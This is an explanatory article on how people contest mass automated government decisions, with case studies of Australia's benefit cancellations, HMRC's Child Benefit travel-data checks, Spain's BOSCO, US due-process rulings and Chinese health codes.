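# Appeals against mass decisions made by opaque algorithms

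## What mass binding automated decisions are, and how they go wrong

Governments use software to decide, for very large numbers of people at once, who receives a benefit, who owes a debt and who must stay at home. Most legal systems let people contest such decisions through a complaint to the office responsible, an appeal to a tribunal or a case in court. Legislatures and courts shaped those routes around officials who made decisions one at a time and could explain them afterwards. It is unsettled how well the routes work when a program decides about everybody in the same week, and the Law Commission, the official law-reform body for England and Wales, has included the question in its *14th programme of Law Reform* (2025). According to SCL's *Law Commission announces fourteenth programme of reform*, the commissioners think that public law developed to hold human officials to account and that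 no specific legal framework yet governs automated decisions by the state.

Government News' *Government watchdog updates ADM guidelines* dates automated decisions in Australian government to 2001, and reports that 275 public bodies in New South Wales alone were using them in 2023. The Public Law Project's *Public law litigation in the automated state* reports that a UK legal charity's register of such tools held 55 entries in 2025.

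An *automated decision* is a decision about a person that software produces from data, with no official, or only a nominal one, deciding the case. It is *binding* when it takes effect unless somebody overturns it. For example, a payment stops on the date in the system and stays stopped until the person or the agency acts. It is a *mass* decision when the agency runs the same program over a whole population of claimants, debtors or residents. China's pandemic health codes, in which a colour on a phone determined whether its owner could board a train, met all three definitions. A risk score that moves a file to the top of an investigator's pile is not a binding decision, because nothing happens to the person until the investigator decides.

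The line between binding and advisory systems is less clear than their definitions suggest. Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework penalises unemployed people who miss appointments or job searches. When a person had repeated failures, an official at Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, judged whether they had a reasonable excuse for the latest one. Once the official recorded that there was none, the computer cancelled the payment. The official decided about the excuse, but nobody decided whether to cancel, as the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) sets out. For any system with "a human in the loop", it is therefore useful to ask which step no human takes. *Meaningful human review* is review by a person with the information, time and authority to change the result. Official definitions often don't separate binding systems from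 advisory ones. For example, the New Zealand Law Commission's *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026) covers any digital technology that assists a decision, so counts of "automated" systems probably include both.

An *adverse decision* takes something from a person or refuses them something, for example by stopping a payment, raising a debt or barring their movement. A *wrongful decision* is an adverse decision against someone who should not have received it on the true facts and the law. *Precision* is the share of flagged people who were rightly flagged. If a program flags 1,000 claimants and 600 of them are ineligible, its precision is 60 per cent. The other 400 lose their money if the flag is binding, whereas if it is only a risk score, investigators spend an afternoon on each of them.

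### One decision, stage by stage

Most of these systems are simple. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for Australian agencies, describes a range from programs that calculate a payment rate using a formula in legislation to machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from past data. The systems that have caused the best-known problems are mainly near the formula end.

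The agency starts by collecting records or borrowing them from another agency that gathered them for a different purpose. The typical error at this stage is stale or missing data. If an employer files its payroll late, the agency's records show an employee's earnings stopping in March, just as they would if the job had ended then.

Next comes *data matching*, in which the software compares two sets of records and treats a mismatch as a sign of ineligibility. This works only if both records belong to the same person, which names, birth dates and old addresses do not always establish. When the UK checked Child Benefit claims against travel records, it suspended payment to a childminder who, according to GB News' *HMRC warning*, had no passport. A mix-up with another traveller could explain this, though the cause is not public.

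The program then applies its rule, which can go wrong in two ways. The rule may rely on a proxy that does not measure what the law requires. Child Benefit depends on whether a claimant lives in the UK, while the travel data show only that someone intended to make a journey, as the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) points out. The rule may also contradict the law. In April 2022 the Australian parliament changed "must" to "may" in the provision behind the compliance framework, giving officials discretion over whether to cancel a payment. Nobody changed the software, which kept cancelling payments until July 2024, and 964 people lost their income support in that time. Some of them might also have lost it under a proper decision, but nobody made one, so there is no way to know.

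A rule can also be wrong from the start. After a three-year pandemic pause, American states had to recheck everyone on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. CBS News' *Qualify for Medicaid?* explains that some states' systems assessed each family as a unit, so a child could lose cover because a parent's income was over the adult limit. The error mostly affected children because every state covers them at higher incomes than their parents, as noted in the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *CMS takes swift action to require states to address Medicaid auto-renewal errors* (2023).

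Software can enforce a rule by stopping a payment itself or by sending an order to someone else who must obey it. Revenue NSW, the debt collector for the state of New South Wales, used garnishee orders, which oblige a bank to hand over money from a debtor's account. Officials can also misuse software output meant for another purpose. In 2022 officials in Zhengzhou turned health codes red, for reasons unrelated to infection, for bank customers who had come to demand their savings.

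The last step is *notice*, the message that tells a person of a decision, its grounds and how to challenge it. If notice is late, vague or missing, a wrong decision may stand because the only person who knows the true facts never learns what to dispute. Thousands of people in New South Wales found out about the garnishee orders by looking at their bank balance, according to Information Age's *NSW bank raiding AI was unlawful*.

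### Three ways of being opaque

The simplest cause of opacity is secrecy. Electricity suppliers in Spain use a government program, BOSCO, to check whether an applicant qualifies for a discount on power bills. Civio, a Spanish foundation that campaigns for open government, found that BOSCO was refusing people entitled to the discount, and asked for the source code (Civio, *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code*, 2024). The transparency regulator ordered the ministry to release the technical specification and test results but let it keep the code secret.

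The government had serious reasons for withholding BOSCO's source code. The program connects to databases that record disability, income and whether an applicant has suffered domestic violence, and the government's technical experts feared that an attacker could study the code for an undiscovered flaw. Its lawyer added that the program was only a tool, and that each refusal was still an ordinary administrative act whose lawfulness a court could check. Two lower courts agreed, but the highest court, the Tribunal Supremo, did not. Its *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025) derived from the constitution a principle of "algorithmic transparency" that can require access to source code. According to Civio's *This is the landmark ruling that sets a new standard* (2025), the fight lasted seven years.

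The answer to the lawyer's point about ordinary review is that a program may not do what its specification says it should. The refusals Civio found came from what the program did, not from its specification. The Commonwealth Ombudsman likewise notes that publishing the rules does not settle whether the code carries them out. An applicant who has only the rules, and a judge who has only the applicant's word, are poorly placed to spot a mismatch.

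The second source is complexity, which can arise without machine learning. The consultancy Deloitte reviewed the software behind the compliance framework in 2025 and found that years of changes had made it unstable. The reviewers could not give any assurance about the integrity of its decisions.

The third source is staff who cannot see why the system decided as it did. In the Australian case, the department's policy team assumed that its lawyers knew how the automation worked, and the lawyers assumed that the policy team understood what the new wording meant. As a result, the department told the Commonwealth Ombudsman, nobody considered the amendment's legal effect on automatic cancellations. When the people responsible for a system misread it, front-line staff are even less likely to understand it. The ombudsman's guide asks that these staff be able to explain an automated decision or know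 whom to pass the question to, and that the system keep a full record of the steps behind each result.

A simple rule can be as opaque as a learned model to the person affected. Paul Miller, the NSW Ombudsman, said people who complained about emptied accounts were not objecting to automation: "They didn't even know about it." After checking the websites of 23 agencies in October 2025, Australia's federal information commissioner's office recommended in *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* that agencies disclose every type of automation they use, including simple calculators.

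### The ladder of remedies

Someone who believes that a decision is wrongful can try several remedies, which differ mostly in who acts and how far the result reaches.

| Remedy | Who acts | What it can do | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction by the agency | The office that made the decision | Fix a record or restore a payment quickly; change the rule for everyone | The agency has to notice the error and admit it |
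| Internal review | The same body, reconsidering its decision | Look at the case again without a hearing or a lawyer | The reviewer usually works from the same records and the same policy |
| Merits review | An independent tribunal | Make a fresh decision on the facts and the law, which replaces the first one | The ruling settles one case while the program keeps running |
| Judicial review | A court | Rule that a decision, or the method behind it, was unlawful | The court usually does not decide the facts afresh |
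| Ombudsman or auditor | An independent watchdog | Examine the whole system, internal papers included, without waiting for an appeal | The watchdog recommends and cannot replace decisions |

Tribunals and courts review decisions that somebody made, so a decision made by a computer is awkward to appeal. Australian drafters solve this with a legal fiction. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2025) tells departments to nominate a person, often the minister or the head of the agency, whom the law will treat as having made the computer's decisions. This gives the appellant someone to appeal against, though that person has never seen the file. The Office's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) lists questions a department still has to settle in its legislation, including whether a tribunal can review a decision that an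 official substitutes for the computer's.

The Law Commission regards judicial review as badly suited to scrutinising automated decisions, and Legal Futures' *Automated decision-making among new Law Commission projects* reports its view that building a proper framework could be called the most significant current challenge in public law. Watchdogs can see more than courts but have less power to compel change. The Commonwealth Ombudsman could form the opinion that the cancellations were contrary to law, but the remedy it offered was seven recommendations. Recommendations are sometimes enough, and the NSW Government announced that Revenue NSW would carry out every one on garnishee orders. Auditors may not look at individual cases at all, and the UK auditors who examined the Child Benefit checks did not.

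Every remedy that requires a complaint depends on *take-up*, the share of people entitled to appeal who do so. If a faulty rule wrongs a hundred people and only five appeal, ninety-five wrongful decisions stand even if all five win. Those ninety-five people need *systemic correction*, which means changing the rule or data behind a wrongful decision and reopening every case it affected. The agency can do this by itself, but the bodies above it can mostly only press it to do so.

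### Why scale matters

A misprogrammed rule gives every matching case the same wrong answer, so comparing those cases doesn't reveal the error. Caseworkers also make mistakes, but their mistakes vary, and colleagues or claimants notice when similar cases are decided differently. The Medicaid fault turned up in 30 states, and nearly 500,000 people had to have their cover restored, according to *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023), a statement from CMS, the federal agency that oversees the programme.

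Automation changes how many decisions an agency can make. When an official had to look at each debtor, staff time limited how many orders Revenue NSW could issue. The New Daily (2021) reports 6,905 garnishee orders in the financial year 2010/11 and more than 1.6 million in 2018/19, a more than 230-fold rise. The system was unlawful from January 2016 to March 2019. The agency then brought back human decision-makers, but the ombudsman found that it did not give them complete information for another three years. Adding people to a process of that size does not by itself restore the attention each case received under the older, slower one.

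Automation often removes discretion that no statute mentioned. An official who learns that a jobseeker missed a morning appointment but turned up in the afternoon may let it go. The Australian government used almost that example to explain why officials should be able to choose whether to cancel payments, but the software did not allow for that choice. The royal commission into Robodebt, Australia's automated scheme for raising welfare debts, called the removal of the human element a key factor in the harm.

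*El empleo opaco de IA o algoritmos por los poderes públicos* (2026), an article on the BOSCO ruling, argues that code that fixes the outcome of every case in advance functions as a regulation and should meet the same standards of public disclosure. The Medicaid case supports this. Some programmers, presumably by accident, added an income test for children to their states' systems. Federal law contained no such test, and no family could have looked it up.

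### The case for automation

Manual decisions carry risks too. Caseworkers using informal discretion can be lenient with one claimant and harsh with the next, and their backlogs harm the people waiting. The Spanish judges who ordered the release of BOSCO's code said automated decisions were unquestionably useful to public bodies. The Public Law Project, which exists largely to challenge the state in court, says automation has "huge potential" to improve the efficiency, accuracy and transparency of decisions.

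The speed of automated decisions matters most in a crisis. In April 2020 the US tax authority used returns it already held to send pandemic relief to tens of millions of households within weeks, far faster than caseworkers reading applications could have. Medicaid's automatic renewal also uses existing data. States must first check the records they already have, such as wage records, so that eligible people keep their insurance without filling in a form. CMS calls automatic renewal one of the strongest tools for keeping them covered. When the fault came to light, it told the states to pause the affected terminations while they repaired their systems, but did not tell them to go back to paper. Software errors are also easier to trace than human ones, because once somebody finds the faulty rule, a query can usually list everyone it affected.

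These arguments are strongest for decisions that give people something. If a program pays a household by mistake, the treasury can absorb the loss, but if it cuts a household off by mistake, people with very little to spare bear the loss until someone corrects the error. The Commonwealth Ombudsman advises agencies to take more care when a decision could do serious harm than when its effects are brief and easy to reverse, by scrutinizing it more closely and planning in advance how to repair errors.

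## Estimating wrongful decisions before launch, and choosing when a decision takes effect

How much care a decision needs depends partly on how often it will be wrong. An agency can estimate this from three numbers before it stops any payments. The *base rate* is the share of the whole population who are ineligible. The *hit rate* is the share of ineligible people whom the program flags. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of eligible people whom it flags.

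Suppose an agency pays 1,000,000 claimants and 1 per cent of them are ineligible. Its program flags 90 per cent of the ineligible claimants and 1 per cent of the eligible ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ineligible | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Eligible | 9,900 | 980,100 | 990,000 |
| Total | 18,900 | 981,100 | 1,000,000 |

Only 9,000 of the 18,900 flagged people are ineligible, so precision is about 48 per cent. If the flag stops the payment, 9,900 people lose money they are entitled to. Yet the program classifies almost 99 per cent of claimants correctly, and a supplier could truthfully advertise that figure. Eligible claimants outnumber ineligible ones by 99 to 1, so a small error rate among them flags about as many people as a high detection rate among the ineligible.

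With *b* for the base rate, *h* for the hit rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate, the general formula is:

precision = (b × h) ÷ (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

Some design changes raise precision much more than others. Raising the hit rate to 100 per cent lifts precision only to 50 per cent, while halving the false-alarm rate lifts it to about 65 per cent. Running the original program only on a group in which 5 per cent are ineligible lifts it to 83 per cent. When ineligible people are rare, precision rarely exceeds 50 per cent unless the false-alarm rate is lower than the base rate.

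An agency can find the base rate by fully investigating a random sample of claimants. For the false-alarm rate, it can run the program over a random sample and investigate everyone flagged. The hit rate is harder to find because investigators must look for ineligible people among those the program did not flag. A pilot measures precision directly, without the hit rate. Its result applies to the launch only if the agency keeps the same population, data and checks, which the UK tax authority did not do.

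### The Child Benefit pilot

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC) pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families, at a cost of £13.3 billion in 2024-25. A parent can claim for a newborn and have no further contact with HMRC until the child turns 16, so someone who moves abroad without reporting it may keep receiving payments for years. HMRC estimated overpayments from all kinds of fraud and error at £270 million in 2024-25, or 2 per cent of spending. These figures come from the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, whose June 2026 investigation is the fullest account of what followed.

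In 2021 HMRC realised that passenger records held by the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, might reveal such moves. The Home Office advised that the data could not establish where anyone lived and were only a starting point for enquiries. The law that allowed the departments to share the data required a pilot first, which ran from March to December 2024.

HMRC sent the Home Office the details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants. The Home Office compared them with airline records and returned 4,262 people who seemed to have been out of the country for 12 weeks or more. HMRC removed 79 for reasons such as death or an existing enquiry. Experienced staff then looked up the remaining 4,183 in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers report wages, and dropped 527 who appeared to have a continuing job in the UK. HMRC immediately suspended payments to the other 3,656 and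 wrote to ask them for proof of residence.

It eventually judged 2,245 of them ineligible, about 1.1 per cent of the random sample. The other 1,938 matches were false alarms, just under 1 per cent of the claimants who were not found ineligible. These rates are close to the invented ones above, and so is the precision, with 54 per cent of the travel matches correct. Precision was 61 per cent among the people who lost payments, because the payroll check had already removed some of the false alarms. Anyone quoting a precision figure should therefore say at which step they measured it.

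Even 54 per cent may be too high. HMRC ended the payments of anyone who did not reply, so some of the "ineligible" may have been UK residents who never opened the letter. About 14 per cent of the pilot's ineligible findings were overturned on appeal, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*. The audit office's count seems to include those reversals, but it can't include eligible people who neither replied nor appealed.

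HMRC regarded the pilot as a success. Its other Child Benefit enquiries found fraud or error in about 50 per cent of cases, and it took the pilot's 61 per cent as confirmation that it was right to suspend payments immediately. On the same figures, 1,411 eligible claimants went without the benefit while they proved where they lived. HMRC estimated that the pilot had prevented £15 million in incorrect payments. It projected savings of £366 million over the five years to 2029-30, from about 75,000 ineligible claims, and a return of £14 for every £1 spent, compared with the £3 the Treasury usually expects.

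### What HMRC changed at rollout

The first full rollout began in August 2025 without the payroll check at the start. HMRC had meant to use experienced compliance staff, but they were not available in time, and it judged the check too complicated for the temporary workers who replaced them. It moved the check to the end of the process, after the payment had stopped.

HMRC also lengthened the letter for people who had travelled to the European Economic Area, probably the majority of those it contacted. They received 14 pages with more than 70 questions, while travellers to other places got six pages. HMRC had learned from the pilot that it needed more information about people with rights under the Brexit withdrawal agreement. It sent the longer letter to everyone who had travelled to the area, whatever their nationality, without testing it or consulting its own customer-service specialists.

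The third change, which nobody at HMRC decided to make, was that the Home Office data covered the previous five years of travel instead of the 12 months used in the pilot. HMRC found out only after the rollout had begun. It had been monitoring the proportion of records that matched, which stayed about the same as in the pilot. That proportion predicts how many people a program will flag, but not how many of the flags are right.

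The wider window brought in old journeys. The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* describes a father who took his family to Vienna for five days in 2023, flying from and back to Heathrow. Two years later HMRC wrote that it had no record of his return. He worked for a supermarket chain, so the payroll check would probably have cleared him. HMRC also opened enquiries about children born after the supposed absence.

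Other errors came from known gaps in the records. One family had missed their flight because their child had a seizure at the departure gate. The matching used only flights, so people who flew out and came home by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel appeared never to have returned. Many people in Northern Ireland fly home through Dublin and cross a land border that has no passport checks. HMRC opened enquiries on 826 claimants in Northern Ireland, and 744 of them were eligible, its chief executive told Parliament's Treasury Committee in a letter that September (Marks, 2026).

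### How the numbers came in

HMRC opened a few hundred enquiries a week in August 2025, then sped up from the middle of September, reaching 5,240 in the week beginning 20 October. Claimants had a month to reply, so HMRC received evidence about the quality of each week's flags well after it had sent out the next few batches. It had opened almost 6,000 enquiries by 28 September but did not start deciding cases until October.

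The first warning was a rise in phone calls. Weekly calls, as a share of open enquiries, rose from 4 per cent in mid-September to 13 per cent two weeks later. HMRC recognised that it had a problem around the middle of October, yet it opened about 9,800 more enquiries in the weeks beginning 13 and 20 October, two-fifths of the total. Formal complaints about Child Benefit did not rise, so an agency relying on complaints alone would have missed the problem. HMRC had no target or direct measure for claimants' experience.

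By the time it stopped opening new enquiries at the end of October, HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 people before hearing from any of them. By April 2026 it had confirmed 38 per cent as ineligible and either confirmed 59 per cent as eligible or cleared them through payroll records, while 3 per cent were undecided. In its press notice the National Audit Office mentions "over 8000" eligible claimants who lost payments, but that seems to leave out the 5,327 cleared through payroll records. Including them brings the total to 14,156.

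On a like-for-like basis, precision fell from 54 per cent of matches in the pilot to 38 per cent in the rollout. Part of the fall may come from the way HMRC tried to fix the problem. Once the trouble was obvious, it let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents and used a looser payroll check than before. The auditors thought the phone calls had probably made it easier to pass, so some ineligible claimants may be among the 59 per cent. Precision fell more among people who lost payments, from 61 per cent to 38 per cent, because in the pilot the payroll check had protected people before their money stopped.

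Precision figures from the first months of such a system are likely to be wrong, because eligible people answer letters quickly and payroll checks clear them in bulk, while many ineligible cases close only when a deadline passes without a reply. At the end of 2025 only 8 per cent of the closed cases were ineligible, and by February the figure was 41 per cent. Appeals have since brought it down to 39 per cent, with about 14,400 claimants eligible and 9,300 ineligible in late July 2026. Sledge (2026), in *HMRC slammed for 'egregious error' as 71% wrongly accused*, reported that HMRC told MPs in January that 17,048 of the suspended parents were legitimate claimants. In March HMRC corrected the legitimate share to about 60 per cent. An internal HMRC forecast obtained by The Detail had overestimated the ineligible share, at 64 per cent.

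### Who was responsible

At a workshop in May 2025, operations staff, analysts and policy staff agreed to drop the payroll check and lengthen the form. An internal audit that December found that the scheme had no senior responsible owner, the official who answers for a project in the British civil service. It also had no forum to approve the move from pilot to routine operation, and nobody had formally assessed the risks of the changes. The staff told the auditors that they had felt empowered to make such decisions at their level.

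A cross-government board approved the wider rollout based on the pilot's results. HMRC did not tell the board that it was about to change the process that had produced those results. It had no duty to, because the board's job was to oversee data sharing. The board has since said it would expect to hear about major changes, and it now asks agencies to declare them every year.

HMRC had assessed the effect on claimants beforehand. It expected to include some eligible people, fewer than 1 per cent of all recipients, and predicted a "small additional administrational burden" for them. The estimate of scale was right, since the 14,400 families affected were about 0.2 per cent of 6.9 million. But the share of suspensions that were mistaken, 59 per cent, is a better measure for judging a suspension, because the share of all recipients counts millions of families whose payments never stopped.

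HMRC also says that it did not use automated decision-making, because staff had to step in to suspend each payment and could take other circumstances into account. Whether those staff really made the decisions depends on what they could see. Without the payroll check, the remaining early checks looked for things like deaths, government employees posted abroad and enquiries already under way, but not whether the claimant had come home. For an ordinary family, the travel match was therefore in effect the only basis for stopping the money.

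### The repair and the second rollout

HMRC changed the process within two to four weeks of seeing the problem. It trained the new staff to run a simplified payroll check, which restored 5,327 payments by mid-November. It gave everyone four more weeks to reply, set up a dedicated phone team and apologised. It backdated the payments of eligible claimants and offered compensation to those who could show financial loss or distress. By April 2026 it had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation, an average of about £63. Between August 2025 and February 2026 staff handled more than 22,500 calls about the scheme, nearly one for each suspended payment.

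According to the Public Accounts Committee's *HMRC's anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026), MPs on the Treasury Committee called the approach cavalier. The second rollout, which began in March 2026, changed most of what they might have objected to in the first.

| | Pilot (2024) | First rollout (2025) | Second rollout (from March 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll check | Before payment stops | After payment stops | Before any letter |
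| When payment stops | With the first letter | With the first letter | After a month without a reply |
| Enquiries opened | 3,656 | 23,794 | Almost 4,100 by 27 July 2026 |
| Found ineligible | 61% of enquiries | 38% of enquiries | Almost half of the first 650 closed |

HMRC first capped new enquiries at 50 a week and raised the cap to 100 in late April, while a separate team checked every case. It added ferry and rail records, and left out children born after the supposed absence and Northern Ireland residents who had travelled to Ireland. It also cut the number of documents it asks for as evidence from four to two.

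At almost half, the figure is still worse than the pilot's 61 per cent, despite the extra checks. It will probably rise, because the cases of people who reply are again likely to be among the first to close. But the payroll check doesn't help people who are self-employed or live on benefits, who make up most of the cases, according to The Detail. Whatever the final figure, an eligible parent who is flagged by mistake and replies in time now has to do some paperwork but loses no money.

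The first rollout saved an estimated £60 million, but HMRC had expected £128 million from the first year. Marks wrote in September 2026 that savings over the whole period would fall short of the original estimate of about £350 million, and HMRC planned to revise the figure for HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026). The auditors advised HMRC to keep trying new methods, with a clearer idea of how much risk it was prepared to take with eligible claimants.

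### Acting first and hearing first

An agency can stop a payment before hearing from the claimant, as HMRC did in 2025, or hear from the claimant before deciding whether to stop it. The United States Supreme Court set out the reasons for each approach in two decisions. These do not bind British agencies, but the reasoning applies to almost any benefit.

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New Yorkers on welfare challenged the way the city ended their aid. The city gave seven days' notice and let recipients protest in writing to a more senior official, but they could have an oral hearing only after the money had stopped. The Supreme Court held by five votes to three that the hearing had to come first. Justice William Brennan reasoned that an eligible person cut off during the dispute may have nothing to live on, and that searching for food and rent leaves little time to get the mistake corrected.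 The city had to give recipients notice with reasons, a chance to speak in person and question witnesses, and a decision from somebody impartial who relied only on the evidence at the hearing.

Justice Hugo Black argued in dissent that if removing people from the rolls became slow and expensive, officials would investigate longer before admitting anyone, and people in need would have to wait for help. The objection still has force for any agency that can move its checks from the end of a claim to the start.

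*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) went the other way. George Eldridge received disability benefits until officials concluded, from a questionnaire and medical reports, that he could work again. They told him why and invited a written reply, then ended the payments, leaving him to ask for a hearing afterwards. By six votes to two the court found this sufficient. Justice Lewis Powell's opinion set out three factors that American courts still use:

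1. the private interest that the decision affects;
2. the risk of a mistaken decision under the existing procedure, and the probable value of any additional safeguard;
3. the government's interest, including the money and staff time that the safeguard would take.

Powell distinguished Eldridge's case from the New York families' on the first two points. Disability benefit did not depend on financial need, so losing it was less likely to leave somebody destitute. The decision also rested mainly on doctors' written reports, where a hearing adds less than it does in a dispute about whether somebody is telling the truth. Brennan, now in dissent, answered that Eldridge's family had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession. The parties also disagreed about the error rate, with figures ranging from 3.3 to 58.6 per cent of decisions reversed, depending on which decisions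 they counted. HMRC could similarly describe the same mistakes as under 1 per cent of recipients or 59 per cent of suspensions.

Child Benefit resembles Eldridge's benefit on the first factor, because parents do not have to be poor to claim it. But the second factor strongly favours a check before payments stop, because an airline's passenger list is much weaker evidence of where a family lives than a doctor's report is of whether a patient can work. The extra safeguard was also cheap, because HMRC already held the payroll records that cleared 22 per cent of the people it had suspended.

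### An illustrative comparison

An agency can turn the three factors into a rough sum. Acting first harms eligible people for as long as the agency takes to correct its mistakes. Hearing first lets ineligible people keep collecting until the notice period ends. Hearing first therefore costs less when

share wrong × harm per day × days to correct > share right × loss per day × days of notice

The figures below are illustrative and do not measure what HMRC's choice cost. They assume 30 days' notice, and that a day's missing payment hurts an eligible family as much as a day's overpayment costs the treasury. With the first rollout's 59 per cent wrong and 38 per cent right, the break-even correction time is 30 × 38 ÷ 59, or about 19 days. If the agency needs longer than that to correct mistakes, it should hear people before stopping their payments. With the pilot's 46 per cent wrong and 54 per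 cent right, the break-even time is about 35 days.

The pilot's 46 per cent includes people whom the payroll check had cleared before they lost anything. Among those whose payments stopped, 39 per cent were suspended wrongly and 61 per cent rightly. At those rates, suspending first cost less as long as HMRC corrected its mistakes within about 48 days, so it was a defensible choice in the pilot. Among the Northern Ireland claimants, nine in ten of whom were eligible, suspending first would have cost less only if HMRC had corrected its mistakes within about three days. A designer can do this calculation separately for each group that the data describe badly, and give those groups a hearing before suspension even if nobody else gets one.

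HMRC could not tell the auditors how long it took on average to restore a payment, which is the most important number for this calculation. The published figures allow a rough minimum. The average enquiry opened around 5 October 2025. If eligible people's cases opened at the same pace as everyone else's, and each case closed on the first day of the month in which HMRC counted it as closed, eligible claimants waited at least five weeks on average, well beyond the 19-day mark.

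Waiting would also have been cheap. At the 2026-27 rate of £44.95 a week for a family with two children, giving all 9,300 ineligible claimants a month's notice would have cost roughly £1.8 million, about 3 per cent of the £60 million that HMRC says the first rollout saved. Nearly all of that saving came from ending claims that would otherwise have continued, so a month's delay would have preserved most of it.

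Assuming equal daily amounts hides the main disagreement, which is about hardship. HMRC could fairly point out that it backdated every eligible claimant's payments, so the lasting financial loss was small. If a missing day's payment does almost no harm, acting first is better at almost any precision. But a parent cannot buy school shoes in October with money that arrives in December, and claimants described distress at having to hand over bank statements and medical records. With the first rollout's precision and a five-week wait, hearing first does less harm overall if a missing day's payment harms a family at least about 55 per cent as much as an overpaid day harms the treasury. For households that live from one payment to the next, the harm is surely greater than that.

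Recovering overpayments reduces the cost of a notice period. When HMRC ends a claim, it calculates a debt and considers whether to collect it, so it gets back some of the money paid during the notice period. Collection is presumably harder from people who have moved abroad, the group this scheme was looking for.

Deterrence may favour acting first, if people report a move sooner because they know that payments can stop without warning. The effect is probably small, since losing one extra month's money matters much less than the chance of being caught. The comparison should also include public trust, which the auditors found the first rollout had damaged.

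The comparison does not apply to some decisions. A debtor who learns that the state is about to empty their bank account can move the money, and delaying a quarantine order until after a hearing leaves other people exposed to infection.

Hearing first protects only the people the agency reaches. Advice groups told HMRC that a month was tight because its letters can take weeks to arrive. Doubling the notice to 60 days would double the tipping point for the first rollout to about 39 days, so by this calculation giving claimants more time weakens the case for hearing first. HMRC compromised in the second rollout by suspending the payment if nobody replies within a month, then waiting another month before making a final decision. A parent who was in hospital when the first letter came loses some money but still has time to save the claim.

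HMRC now proposes to look further back through the travel records to recover some of the lost savings. It promises to exclude absences that ended before the claim began and not to investigate the same person twice for the same trip. HMRC measured the precision of its checks in the first half of 2026 using the current window. Testing a small random sample with the longer window, before any parent gets a letter, would show whether that precision still holds.

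## Fast orders in an emergency: China's health codes and Israel's phone-tracked quarantine

A quarantine order cannot wait for a hearing as a benefit suspension can, so during the Covid-19 pandemic governments isolated people first and considered their objections afterwards. China and Israel used software to isolate people very quickly. China relied on its coloured health codes. In Israel, the domestic security service used phone records to find people who had been near a patient, and the Health Ministry texted them orders to isolate.

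### The case for acting first

After civil-rights groups challenged the phone tracking in court, Israel's government argued for acting quickly. The State Attorney's Office estimated in its written reply, *כתב תשובה לעתירה מטעם המשיבים 2-5* (2020), that an infected person becomes infectious after three or four days on average and notices symptoms, if any, after five or six.

Suppose a patient infects a colleague on day 4, feels ill on day 6 and tests positive on day 7. The colleague becomes infectious on day 7 or 8, so officials have about a day to find them and send them home. If officials first hold a hearing that takes three days, the colleague spends two or three of those days infectious and at work.

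Interviewers who asked patients whom they had met could not always work that fast. In December 2020 Israel had about 3,000 interviewers, who could question at most about 2,500 patients a day. At the peak of the second wave, more than 9,000 people had tested positive in a single day. An interview began three to seven hours after the diagnosis, and reaching about 70 per cent of the patient's contacts took another four to twelve hours. Patients also forget people or refuse to name them. Phone records avoid most of these problems. The government added that each patient was infecting 1.27 others on average, enough to double the number of cases every two weeks, and that vaccination had just begun, so postponing an infection might prevent it altogether.

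Another advantage of the Chinese codes was that people with a green code could go out. A government that can't tell who is risky has to confine everybody. The law scholars Shen and Wang (2023), in *Regulating China's health code system to prepare for future pandemics*, criticise the codes at length but credit them with helping to restore the country's economic and social life.

These arguments justify sending someone home before hearing their objection, but they are a much weaker reason for taking a week to answer it. The person is already at home while they wait, and the delay protects other people only if the order was right.

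### How a health code got its colour

Chinese cities built the codes with technology companies. The Shenzhen government and Tencent, the company behind the messaging app WeChat, launched the first on 9 February 2020, and almost every city had one by the end of March, according to Liu (2021), in *Seeing Like a State, Enacting Like an Algorithm*. National standards called for four kinds of data: the person's identity, their health that day, the places they had visited, and medical information such as test results. Users supplied some of this in a questionnaire about their symptoms, travel and contacts over the past two weeks. Shen and Wang add that the authorities also used phone positions and records from airlines, railways, buses and payment services.

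Software turned all this into a colour. Green allowed normal movement, and yellow kept a person out of public places until the code changed. Red meant 14 days of isolation, in a designated hotel or at home. The rules behind the colours were not transparent, so someone whose code turned red could not tell whether the cause was a train journey, a test result or an answer in the questionnaire.

The system depended on a lot of human labour. Guards and shop staff checked each visitor's phone at the entrances to housing compounds, offices, supermarkets and stations. They were supposed to stop anyone without a green code and report them to the disease-control department. At some entrances visitors also had to scan a code for that location, which added the visit to their history. Older neighbourhoods had no gates, so local staff put up iron fences to create entrances they could guard.

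Enforcement varied widely. A film director who visited more than ten cities told Liu that in 95 per cent of places nobody checked whether he had scanned. Elsewhere, a flat battery could keep someone out just as a red code would. One office worker's phone died when she went downstairs to collect a delivery, and she argued for twenty minutes with a guard who had just watched her leave.

Local versions of the code also conflicted. Most cities ran their own system and did not share data with the others, while provincial and national codes operated alongside them. A traveller arriving in Chongqing had to register for two codes. Officials could disregard a green code. A retired teacher drove from Harbin to Qingdao with green codes from both cities, but neighbours noticed his Harbin number plate, and five people from the local government came to tell him to stay at home for two weeks. He had to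 call the city's disease-control centre to confirm his status. Senior officials could be punished for an outbreak in their area, so they had far more reason to add restrictions than to lift them.

### Appealing against a red code

One of Liu's interviewees, a student in Tianjin whom the article calls Qiangzi, had a red code in mid-March 2020 for no reason he knew of. The guard at his housing compound would not let him in, so he climbed over the wall and called the health-code helpline. The person who answered could file an appeal but could not tell him what was wrong or change the colour. He waited at home, afraid that the police or a doctor would knock and the neighbours would talk. At two in the morning the code turned green, and nobody ever explained why.

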